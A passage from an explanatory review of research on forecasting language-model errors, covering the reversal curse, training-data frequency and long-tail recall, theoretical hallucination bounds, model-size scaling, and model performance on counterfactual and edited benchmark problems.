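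These were small models on an artificial task designed to expose the problem, so the results don't show how many errors in commercial systems have this cause. They do suggest that an answer should be difficult if its first tokens depend on work that only appears later. The first digit of a sum, for example, can depend on carries from the last digits, and researchers have found it useful to train models to write sums in reverse. A chain of thought can also help, because it puts the work before the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan also conjecture that next-token training makes it hard to learn to plan a story, because the writer must decide on later events before writing earlier ones, but they acknowledge that this is difficult to test.

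### Facts learned in one direction

The order of the text can also affect which facts a model can recall. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models further on short statements about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They used 30 facts of each type and wrote each fact in 30 wordings, always with the name and description in the same order.

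The largest model was a version of GPT-3. When the description came first both in training and in the question, it gave the right name 96.7% of the time. When the name came first in both, it gave the right description 50% of the time, partly because descriptions are harder to match exactly than names. But when the question reversed the order used in training, accuracy was 0.1% or lower. The model did not give the correct name a higher probability than a random name from the same set. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and training on other facts in both orders did not help.

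The training loss may explain this failure. For the statement about Daphne Barrington, it includes a term for the film's title given her name, but none for her name given the title. Berglund and colleagues suggest that an update may therefore add information about the film to the model's representation of her without adding information about her to its representation of the film. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives a similar explanation. The problem is with recall, since GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact that is in its prompt.

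GPT-4 seemed to have the same weakness with real people. Berglund and colleagues asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named a parent 79% of the time. When they gave it the names of the parents it had identified and asked for the child, it was right 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

This result is harder to interpret than the one with invented people. The researchers call it tentative because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data. They also asked the second question only for pairs where GPT-4 had already answered the first correctly, so the comparison was bound to favour the first. Output probability alone would make the question about the son easier, since "Tom Cruise" is far more common in text than "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". Input probability would make it harder, because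 the question starts from the obscure name, and so would the order of facts in the training text, if writers usually mention the celebrity first. GPT-4's answers suggest that output probability was not the main influence here, but they don't distinguish between the other two explanations.

If the objective causes the reversal curse, a different objective should remove it, and several studies support this. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed but names kept intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed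 questions. They argue that more text would not be enough, because many facts are so rare that they may never appear in the other order.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined which part of such a remedy is necessary. Gemma-3 4B, a model released in 2025, still scored close to 0% on reversed facts after ordinary next-token training. It scored 45% on the invented celebrities after training on copies of each statement with some words hidden, each followed by the full statement. BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words, scored 86%, but it is a different model, so the difference in scores cannot be attributed to the training method alone. When the name was never hidden, accuracy fell to 0% with both methods. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that training must require the model to predict the name from the description.

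That may be too strict. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the next-token objective and added no reversed facts. They instead added statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which give no information about whom Alice married. A model with a billion parameters then answered 50% of reversed questions correctly, up from almost none. The added statements do require the model to predict the name, but not from the other half of the fact.

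Ma and colleagues also prove a result for a very simple Transformer. When it learns only forward facts, the correct name ties exactly with the other possible names on a reversed question. When it also learns the additional statements, the correct name ranks above the others. The proof assumes that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", so it doesn't show how a full-sized model will behave. Still, the proof and the experiment together are good evidence that the next-token objective does not make the curse inevitable. Forecasting this kind of error would require knowing the order in which facts appear in the training data and whether the developers used any of these remedies.

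### Do errors have to compound?

Another argument against next-token prediction concerns the length of the answer. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and others have argued that small errors accumulate as a model writes. Suppose the chance of a wrong token is ε at every step, and only one sequence of L tokens counts as correct. Bachmann and Nagarajan give the chance of producing that sequence without an error as approximately

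(1 − ε)^L

If each token has a probability ε = 0.01 of being wrong, and errors are independent, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one error.

The calculation is correct, but its assumptions often fail. Most prose has many acceptable continuations, so an unexpected token is not necessarily an error. Errors also tend to occur at particular points. In the path-finding task, the models went wrong at the first node and then followed the chosen arm almost perfectly. Their accuracy depended on the number of arms, and a longer path did not produce the steady decline that the formula predicts.

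The formula also leaves out correction. A model can't go back and delete a token it has written, which McCoy and colleagues include among the likely consequences of autoregression, but it can write a correction later. Bachmann and Nagarajan also note that a separate program could check the text as the model writes it and return to an earlier point after a mistake. A small extension of the calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose an answer that is on track goes wrong with probability ε at each token, and an answer that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability c at each token. Over a long answer, the chance of being wrong at the end settles at

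ε / (ε + c)

With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.1, this is 9%, and it stays at 9% however long the answer gets. If c is only 0.001, the chance of being wrong after 200 tokens is 81%, which is hardly better than with no correction. Whether errors compound therefore depends on how often a model detects and corrects them, which the next-token objective does not determine. Some errors may be particularly hard to detect. If a model produced a wrong sentence because it was fluent and common, it may well judge the sentence correct on a second reading.

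Bachmann and Nagarajan regard the path-finding failure as more serious than compounding errors, because they think no checking program can recover a plan that the model never learned. This seems too strong for their own task, where the models chose an arm at random and followed it correctly. A program that rejected paths with the wrong end point would usually find the right one after a few attempts, although it would then be doing the search that the model had failed to learn.

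Length is still a sensible predictor of errors, but human projection would lead to the same forecast.

### The goal does not determine the mechanism

All of these arguments infer how a model will behave from how it was trained. One objection is that a network could meet the same training goal in many different ways, and researchers cannot tell from the goal which one it has learned. McCoy and colleagues accept this. They expect a model to behave in some ways as if it multiplied a likelihood by a prior, but they do not claim that it performs this calculation. They work at what the vision scientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns the problem a system has to solve and leaves open how the system solves it.

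There is evidence that models with similar behaviour can work differently. Coda-Forno and colleagues examined the internal representations of models that could answer questions about a fact in both directions. The representations of the fact and the reversed fact were far apart, which suggests that the models stored them separately rather than storing the fact once and using it for both questions. The arrangement of the representations also differed between the two training methods. The researchers tested only for simple, linear connections between the representations, so a more complicated link remains possible.

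The objection is stronger when different mechanisms lead to different errors. In the path-finding task, a model could fit the training examples either by tracing paths backwards or by combining the shortcut with memorized first nodes. Both methods would get the same training score, but only tracing works on new graphs. Similarly, a network that learned a general rule for shifting letters by any number should do no worse on rare shifts. Claude 3, a model from Anthropic, did well on some rare shifts, which McCoy and colleagues take as a sign that it had a more general method than the other models they tested. It still did especially well on the common shift of 13.

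The next-token objective alone does not imply these cipher errors. If the examples in the training text are decoded correctly, a perfect predictor would give almost all the probability to the correct decoding, and the prior would make no difference. The errors occur because real models are imperfect predictors, and how imperfect they are depends on their data, architecture and training. The Bayesian argument lets us predict the direction in which an imperfect model is likely to err, but not how often it will do so.

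## Does the frequency of a fact in training text predict whether a model gets it right?

GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021, was over 20 percentage points more accurate at multiplying by 24 than by 23, and 24 is the more common number in text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues argue in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) that a model that had learned to multiply should do about equally well with both. They could examine the effect of frequency because the model's training data, the Pile, is public.

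The researchers counted how often each whole number with fewer than seven digits appeared in the Pile, and how often two terms appeared within five words of each other. For multiplication, they used 5,000 questions in which the first number was below 100 and among the 200 most frequent in the Pile, and the second was between 1 and 50. They ranked the first numbers by frequency and subtracted the model's accuracy on the least frequent tenth from its accuracy on the most frequent tenth. The table shows this gap for several tasks. For conversions between units of time, they ranked the numbers by how often each appeared with the unit.

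| Task | Worked examples in the prompt | Overall accuracy | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0 | 5.4% | 18.0 |
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2% | 16.8 |
| Minutes to seconds | 16 | 58.4% | 82.7 |
| Decades to years | 8 | 99.6% | 0.0 |

The gap tends to be small when a model gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, so the figures for different tasks are hard to compare. The last row is for converting decades to years, which only takes adding a zero. After eight examples, frequency made no difference on this task, as one would expect if the model had learned that rule.

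Frequency may not be the cause of the other gaps. The most frequent numbers in text are mostly small or round, and those are also easier to multiply, for people as well as for models. This objection applies less to the comparison of 23 and 24, but that is a single pair. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and acknowledge that other factors may be involved. Even the "rare" numbers in their test appeared millions of times in the Pile, so the model had many chances to learn them.

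### Counting the documents behind a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. For most facts, counting a single term isn't enough, because a page can mention Dante without saying where he was born. They used an entity linker, a program that matches names in text to entries in a database, so "Alighieri" also counts as a mention of Dante. Running it over five text collections, 2.1 terabytes in all, took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

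They then gave trivia questions to models whose training text was public. The accuracy of the largest, BLOOM-176B, rose from 25% to over 55% as the number of relevant documents rose from ten to ten thousand. The document counts are rough. The researchers read one document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

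Simpler counts were less informative. The number of documents that mention only the subject, or only the answer, also correlated with accuracy, but that correlation disappeared among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. The overall correlation probably arose because famous people and places appear in many documents of every kind.

The study also supports using counts from public text when a model's training data are secret. Document counts for the trivia questions followed much the same order in all five collections, with Spearman correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between collections. This agreement applies to well-documented trivia, and the cipher counts discussed earlier show that it need not extend to other material.

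Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, using human answers to Natural Questions, a set of questions with supporting Wikipedia text. People were most accurate on the rarest facts, and models that received the supporting paragraph showed the same trend. The rare questions were therefore not harder to understand. But the people had the text in front of them, so the comparison doesn't show that people remember rare facts any better than models do. Someone who predicts a model's mistakes by assuming it errs as a person would might also expect more mistakes about an obscure poet than about Dante.

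### What happens when the documents are gone

Kandpal and colleagues tested for a causal effect by training two models of 4.8 billion parameters, one on C4 and the other on a copy of C4 without the documents relevant to certain trivia questions. They grouped questions by how many relevant documents each had and used 100 from each group. Deleting the documents removed about 30% of the text. The second model was much less accurate than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few, with little difference between them.

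This experiment is much stronger evidence than a correlation because both models answered the same questions. But it compares training on all the relevant documents with training on none, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy improves when a fact appears in 100 documents rather than 10. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. The researchers compared the models only on questions whose documents they had deleted. Comparing them on questions whose documents remained would have shown how much of the drop came from the shorter training.

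Search tools have since made some counts much easier. Infini-gram can count any exact phrase in trillions of tokens almost instantly, and OLMoTrace finds passages in the OLMo models' training data that match a model's output word for word. Researchers can use these tools to check whether a model copied an answer, right or wrong, from its training data. But exact matching can miss other wordings of the same fact, and a matching passage isn't necessarily what led the model to its answer.

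Searching training data for exact matches can also miss the statistic that predicts accuracy. According to Razeghi and colleagues, GPT-3's developers found few written-out sums in its training data and concluded that memorization probably didn't explain its success at arithmetic. But for GPT-J-6B, how often a single number from a sum appeared in the Pile, its training data, was enough to predict much of the model's accuracy, whether or not the whole sum had ever appeared there.

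### Page views and when to look something up

A user deciding whether to trust an answer can't count the documents that contain the correct answer, because the user doesn't know it yet. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, therefore relied only on the subject named in the question, using the monthly views of its Wikipedia page as a stand-in for frequency. They tested this on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions they built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The questions cover 16 kinds of relation, such as a person's occupation or a film's director.

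Popularity, measured by page views, correlated with accuracy for almost every relation. The correlation between log page views and a correct answer was about 0.4 for the best GPT-3 model and about 0.1 for a small model, GPT-Neo-1.3B. GPT-3 answered 35% of all questions correctly. If log page views are normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers, a correlation of 0.4 at that accuracy implies an AUROC of about 0.74. That is useful for a predictor that needs no access to the model or its training data, but the predictor would still misjudge many questions.

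The effect of popularity also depends on the kind of relation. On questions about which country something is in, accuracy was high regardless of popularity, apparently because the models could often guess from the name. Predictions based on page views would therefore overestimate errors on these questions.

Mallen and colleagues then used popularity to decide when a model should look up an answer. Their systems retrieved a passage from Wikipedia and added it to the prompt. For GPT-3, this corrected 17% of the answers but changed another 10% from right to wrong, usually because the passage didn't contain the answer. Retrieval helped most with obscure subjects, while for popular ones it made little difference or lowered accuracy. So they set a popularity threshold for each relation and used retrieval only for subjects below it. The best such system answered 46.5% of questions correctly, 5.3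 percentage points more than the best system that treated all questions alike.

Kandpal and colleagues also found that retrieval improved accuracy most on rare facts. It didn't completely remove the effect of frequency, because the search program was slightly worse at finding passages about rare facts. Both studies used 2022 models and simple search programs. A current system with web search will probably find more, but retrieval can help with rare facts only if a relevant page exists and the system finds it.

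### A lower limit from facts seen once

A model that hasn't learned a person's birthday can only guess it. The main example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* is the birthday of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper. When asked for the date three times, and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) examines "arbitrary" facts, which can't be worked out from other facts. It shows that, under certain assumptions, a model's rate of false statements about such facts can't be much lower than the share of statements in its training data whose fact appears there only once.

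The Good–Turing estimate approximates the chance that a new statement gives a fact missing from the training set, using the share of training statements whose fact appears only once. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 statements of birthdays. Of these, 200 are about people whose birthday appears once, and 800 are about 80 people whose birthdays appear ten times each. If we remove one statement at random, the chance that the remaining statements don't contain that birthday is 200/1,000, or 20%. By the same reasoning, a new statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that the training set lacks. The estimate uses the share of statements, not the share of people, which is 71% in this example.

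The second step uses calibration, which in Kalai and Vempala's sense means that a model gives pieces of information probabilities that match, on average, how often they occur in real text. New birthdays make up 20% of the real statements, so a calibrated model has to give about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has never seen. It can't tell the right date for a person from the 364 wrong ones, so almost all of that 20% goes to false statements.

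Their simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

false statement rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents, each with at most one such fact. Take a million documents with the same proportions as above, and a perfectly calibrated model. For birthdays, there are 364 falsehoods for every fact, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82. This is far more than the 0.20 it is subtracted from, and the bound is empty. The constant is inversely proportional to the accepted chance of failure, so a bound that holds with 90% probability uses 30 instead of 300. It gives about 0.20 − 0.08 − 0.01, or 11%. The bound is tighter for facts with many more false alternatives, such as who ate what, where and why.

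*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gets closer to 20% by comparing writing with a simpler task, judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true birthdays drawn from real text and half are random false ones. To turn a language model into a judge, accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

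error rate ≥ 2 × (share misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in real text.

If 20% of the true statements give birthdays that the model hasn't seen, and it rejects all of these, it misjudges 10% of the whole test. The bound is 0.20 − 1/364 − δ, or just under 20% for a calibrated model. A model could avoid these errors by only repeating birthdays from its training data. It would then give the accepted statements a total probability of 1, compared with 0.8 in real text, so δ would be 0.2 and the bound would fall below zero.

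### What the bound leaves out

These results apply to base models, the models that pretraining produces. They assume the training data contains no false statements, since those would only add errors. Kalai and Vempala also assume that documents are independent samples from one unchanging source, and their simplest bound requires unseen statements to be, on average, equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the bound, which relaxes this kind of regularity, subtracts a term that grows with the size of the training set, so it guarantees nothing once the training set is large enough.

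Collecting more text may not solve the problem. A fact that appears once in a small collection may appear often in a large one, but larger collections also bring in new rare facts. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear exactly once stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

Calibration is the easiest assumption for developers to change. Post-training can teach a model to withhold an answer, though this makes the model somewhat less calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the usual tests discourage withholding, because they give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has no chance. A test that deducted points for wrong answers would remove that incentive to guess.

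The bound covers only facts seen once, which is a more serious limitation for forecasting errors. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B was still rising between ten and ten thousand documents, a range the bound does not cover. Kalai and Vempala accept this limitation. They find no statistical reason for a model to invent publications, whose titles usually appear many times, for example on CVs and in indexes, or to get sums and comparisons of numbers wrong, since these follow rules. Models do invent publications, so something else must be involved, and Kalai and Vempala mention limited capacity as one candidate.

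### Does a larger model flatten the curve?

Results from the 2022 studies differ somewhat on how much model size helps with rare facts. On the 4,000 least popular questions in PopQA, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the best GPT-3 model scored 19%, so size hardly helped. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts rose steadily but slowly with model size. If the trend continued, BLOOM would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people who had the text in front of them. Estimates for other models and question sets varied, and extrapolating so far beyond the data is risky.

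Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put size and frequency into one formula. They had 38 models list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. OpenAlex, a database of scholarly works, lists about 1.2 million works on the most common topic, climate change, and 32 on the rarest, school dropout prevention in rural areas. Each reference received a score for whether it was real and correctly cited, multiplied by a score for relevance. For 16 models between 1 and 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

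quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where S is the number of works on the topic and P is the number of parameters, evidently in billions. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality, compared with 42% for size alone. It gives these values:

| Parameters | Topic with 32 works | Topic with 1.2 million works |
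|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| 405 billion | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| 10 trillion (far beyond the fitted models) | 0.81 | 0.97 |

Under this formula, increasing model size at first widens the gap between common and rare topics, because small models do badly on both. The gap narrows only when quality on common topics is near its maximum. This could explain why popularity predicted accuracy better for GPT-3 than for smaller models in PopQA.

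Smith and colleagues base the formula on the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has separate directions for, so the concepts interfere with one another. Frequent concepts leave a stronger signal, and larger networks have less interference. This would explain errors on facts that appear many times, which the singleton argument doesn't cover. The data fit this explanation, but Smith and colleagues say other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

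Some of the errors look like the bias towards common text that the Bayesian argument predicts. Qwen3 8B listed an author called Smith for all 24 topics. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book with different years.

The largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout. Their rounded published coefficients give about 33 trillion. However, the contrast between these two topics is based on about 20 references. Across all 24 topics, frequency was almost useless for ranking topics by how well this model would do. The Spearman correlation between frequency and the model's quality was 0.02, compared with a median of 0.55 for all the models. The researchers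 attribute the low correlation to the model's high scores on nearly every topic.

The measure of frequency also has a weakness. A topic with few published works appears less often in training text, but it also leaves a model fewer real works to name, so listing ten is much harder if only 32 exist. The grading is probably sound, although one of the researchers co-founded the service that checked the references. His colleagues compared a sample of the service's results with human judgments and found 94.4% agreement, and the service never accepted an invented reference.

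### Stored but hard to recall

If frequency has become less useful for predicting the newest models' errors, one reason may be that these models have stored most of the facts in the usual tests. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate storing a fact from recalling it, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, and asked it to continue the passage or answer a question about it. To test recall, they left out the passage and asked four questions, two in each direction. A model had to get each question right in more than half of its attempts.

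GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts by this measure, but without a chain of thought they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. The researchers then compared facts from the least viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most viewed fifth. For Gemini-3-Pro, the results were:

| | Least viewed | Most viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
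| Stored facts recalled without a chain of thought | 63.3% | 84.6% |

Rarity therefore had a large effect on recall but only a small one on storage, except in smaller models, where it affected both. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter model.

The storage test may count some answers as stored when the model inferred them from the hundred words of context, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that a model could guess. Developers also tend to favour Wikipedia when they choose training text, which gives even its least viewed pages some advantage over other sources. A fact that appears once in the minutes of a local meeting may well not be stored at all. The findings are therefore compatible with the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), which concludes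 that scaling has raised average performance while failures on rare knowledge persist.

A chain of thought reduced the effect of rarity on recall without removing it. For Gemini-3-Pro, it raised recall by 20.1 points for facts from the least viewed pages and 11.3 points for those from the most viewed, which cut the gap from about 21 points to 12.5. With a chain of thought, models trained to reason recalled 40 to 65% of the stored facts that they had failed to recall directly, but only 5 to 20% of those they hadn't stored. Any improvement is surprising, since recalling where a band first played doesn't require step-by-step reasoning.

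Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found a similar benefit. A model can write down related facts that help it reach the answer, but if it invents some of them, the final answer is more likely to be false. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't do their best reasoning by default when recalling facts, and that reinforcement learning can teach them to do better.

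There is less evidence on synthetic data, which is training text that a model has generated. Calderon and colleagues suggest adding generated questions and answers to the pretraining text so that each fact appears in more forms, but they didn't test this. It might improve recall of facts already in the text, but it can't add facts that the generating model doesn't have.

### When the common version is incomplete

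Frequent exposure can also make a wrong or one-sided answer more likely. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) examines facts on which published accounts disagree, and counts the web documents that support each account. The more one account outnumbered the other, the more often models gave only the more common one. When exposure to the more common account was one standard deviation higher, these partial answers were 14 percentage points more frequent, and failures to recall the fact at all were 10 points less frequent. Models gave complete answers more often when the less common account had more exposure.

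These are correlations, and the counts come from a stand-in for the models' training data. But they suggest that for a disputed fact, a forecaster needs a separate count for each version. A forecaster who counted only how often the subject appears would correctly predict that the model has an answer, but would not know that the answer omits one side of the dispute.

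## What happens when a familiar task is changed?

Researchers can use counterfactual variants to test how far a model depends on the familiar version of a task. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did this with 11 tasks, including arithmetic, programming, chess and music. Each task assumes a set of conditions, which they call a world. In the default world, which most text assumes, numbers are in base 10 and Python counts list positions from 0. In a counterfactual world, numbers might be in base 9, or Python might count from 1.

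Addition follows the same general procedure in base 9 as in base 10. To add 27 and 35 in base 9, one starts with the units, 7 + 5, which make twelve. Twelve is one nine and three left over, so one writes 3 and carries 1. The next column is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 63. Someone who forgot about the change of base would write 62. A model that has learned a general method of addition should do about equally well in both bases, while one that has learned habits specific to base 10 should do worse in base 9.

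A model could also fail because it misunderstood the instructions, so Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check that describes the changed world in the same words but uses a much simpler question. For base 9, the model has to give the next number after 28, for example. The correct answer is 30, and a model that answers 29 is still counting in base 10.

The table shows results for GPT-4, in its version of March 2023, when the prompt told it to think step by step.

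| Task | Usual version | Changed version | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers, in base 10 or base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out what a Python program does, counting from 0 or from 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal, with normal starting positions or with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows, from mostly true or from false premises | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

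Misunderstanding explains little of the drop in the first two tasks. If GPT-4 had misunderstood base 9 in 10% of cases and failed all of those sums, but otherwise done as well as in base 10, it would have scored about 88%, far above its actual 38.6%. The same calculation for Python gives 67%, compared with an actual 24.8%. The check is imperfect, because the researchers had to rely on intuition to decide what counts as a simpler question. For Python, the check also requires the model to work out what a short piece of code does.

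### Common and uncommon variants

GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 (60% and 74%) than in bases 9 and 11 (39% and 57%). Bases 9 and 11 are closer to base 10, but bases 8 and 16 are more common because programmers use them. How common a variant is seems to matter more here than how similar it is to the usual task. McCoy and colleagues found a similar pattern with ciphers, where GPT-4 did far worse on a shift of 2 than on the neighbouring but more common shift of 3. Similarity mattered more for guitar chords. GPT-4 did best on one popular alternative tuning, but its accuracy on the others generally fell as they moved further from the standard tuning.

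A change that seems odd to a person may be common in training text. Google's PaLM 2 worked out the positions of objects more accurately when north and south were swapped (95%) than when they were not (84%). Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because some chart-drawing libraries use an upside-down vertical axis.

The changed tasks may be harder in themselves. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base-9 sums have slightly more digits on average, and that base 11 requires an extra digit symbol. But GPT-4 still scored 83% on four-digit sums in base 10, so an occasional extra digit can hardly explain a drop of 60 points. Difficulty is a more serious concern when GPT-4 had to name a particular note of a famous melody in an unusual key, because musicians often recall such a note in the usual key and then convert it, which adds a step.

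### The same problem with new names and numbers

A milder test keeps the rules of a task and changes only details that should not affect the method. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. GSM8K is public, so its questions may have been in the models' training data. If so, the models should do better on the originals than on the new versions.

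The researchers tested 25 models and report lower accuracy on the new versions, although the drop was negligible for GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. The researchers suggest that models reproduce reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

They also take the variation between sets of new questions as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, scored over 12 percentage points higher on its best set of 100 questions than on its worst. However, chance alone can produce a gap of this size. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of

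√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 points. Over 50 sets, the best score would typically be about 18 points above the worst. The true figure would be lower if some questions were always easy for the model and others always hard, but a gap of 12 points is not surprising. The score on the 100 original questions is also uncertain by several points, which makes a small drop hard to distinguish from noise.

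Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, therefore repeated the main experiment with 20 of the models and a more careful statistical analysis. Their full model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = aⱼ + b·v + c·γ

where p is the chance of a right answer and aⱼ is a baseline for question j, which the original and its new versions share. The variable v is 0 for an original and 1 for a new version, so b measures the effect of the changes. The last term allows for the size of the numbers. To calculate γ, the researchers add up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers written as digits in a question. For a question that contains 44 and 58, γ is about 3.4.

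Without the last term, the effect of the changes was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said the range did not increase significantly. When this was accounted for, the effect was no longer significant for four of the eight models. The size of the numbers stopped mattering when the models wrote a program to do the calculation, which suggests that some errors were in arithmetic and not in understanding the problem. Larger numbers are probably also rarer in training text, so difficulty and frequency are hard to separate, as they are for GPT-J-6B's multiplication.

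This undermines the claim that all the models had the same weakness, but it doesn't show that the weakness was absent. Twenty tests would produce only about one significant result by chance, so at least some of the eight effects are probably real. With 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points could easily fail to reach significance. All the models in the second study were fairly old and had fewer than 30 billion parameters.

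Adding irrelevant details caused much larger drops. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but Llama 3 8B and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues found large drops for every model they tested with such details, including o1-preview, another early reasoning model. They suggest that similar remarks in the training data usually called for subtraction. Długosz and colleagues did not examine this result, so their statistical criticism does not apply to it.

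### A small edit that changes the solution

Some edits leave a problem looking almost the same but make its usual solution wrong. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made two edited versions of each of 279 difficult competition problems. The original method still solved the first version, but not the second. In one original problem, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random to give a presentation, and the chance that they are sitting in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the second version, the three present in a specific order, and the question is the chance that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. This is true for 20 of the 720 possible orderings, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced this to the original problem and answered 1/12.

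| Model | Original problem | Edited, same method | Edited, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The two reasoning models, o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, did about as well as before when the same method still worked. They lost 14 to 16 points when it did not, but the problems that needed a new method were also harder by design. Huang and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by reading 20 wrong solutions. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to the model applying a memorized method that no longer worked. With so few cases, the true share for o1-mini could be from about 20% to 64%.

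The results for MetaMath, an older model specialized in mathematics, give clearer evidence of memorization. MetaMath solved 32% of the original problems taken from the training portion of a public collection and 5% of those from the test portion. After edits that left the solution method the same, it solved 7% of the training problems and 8% of the test problems. The edits removed almost all of its advantage on the training problems. Someone who knew which problems developers were likely to have used for training could have predicted this drop.

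Reasoning models did much worse on edited puzzles that should have been easy. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 158 simple Chinese puzzles and school problems and changed a key condition in each. In one problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the edited version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

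The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1 solved about 86% of the original problems but only 23% and 30% of the edited versions, respectively. A long chain of thought made little difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 25% of the edited problems with one and 27% without. The gap is this large partly because the researchers looked for originals that leading models could solve. But the edited problems were meant to be simple too, so this selection can't explain why the models failed most of them.

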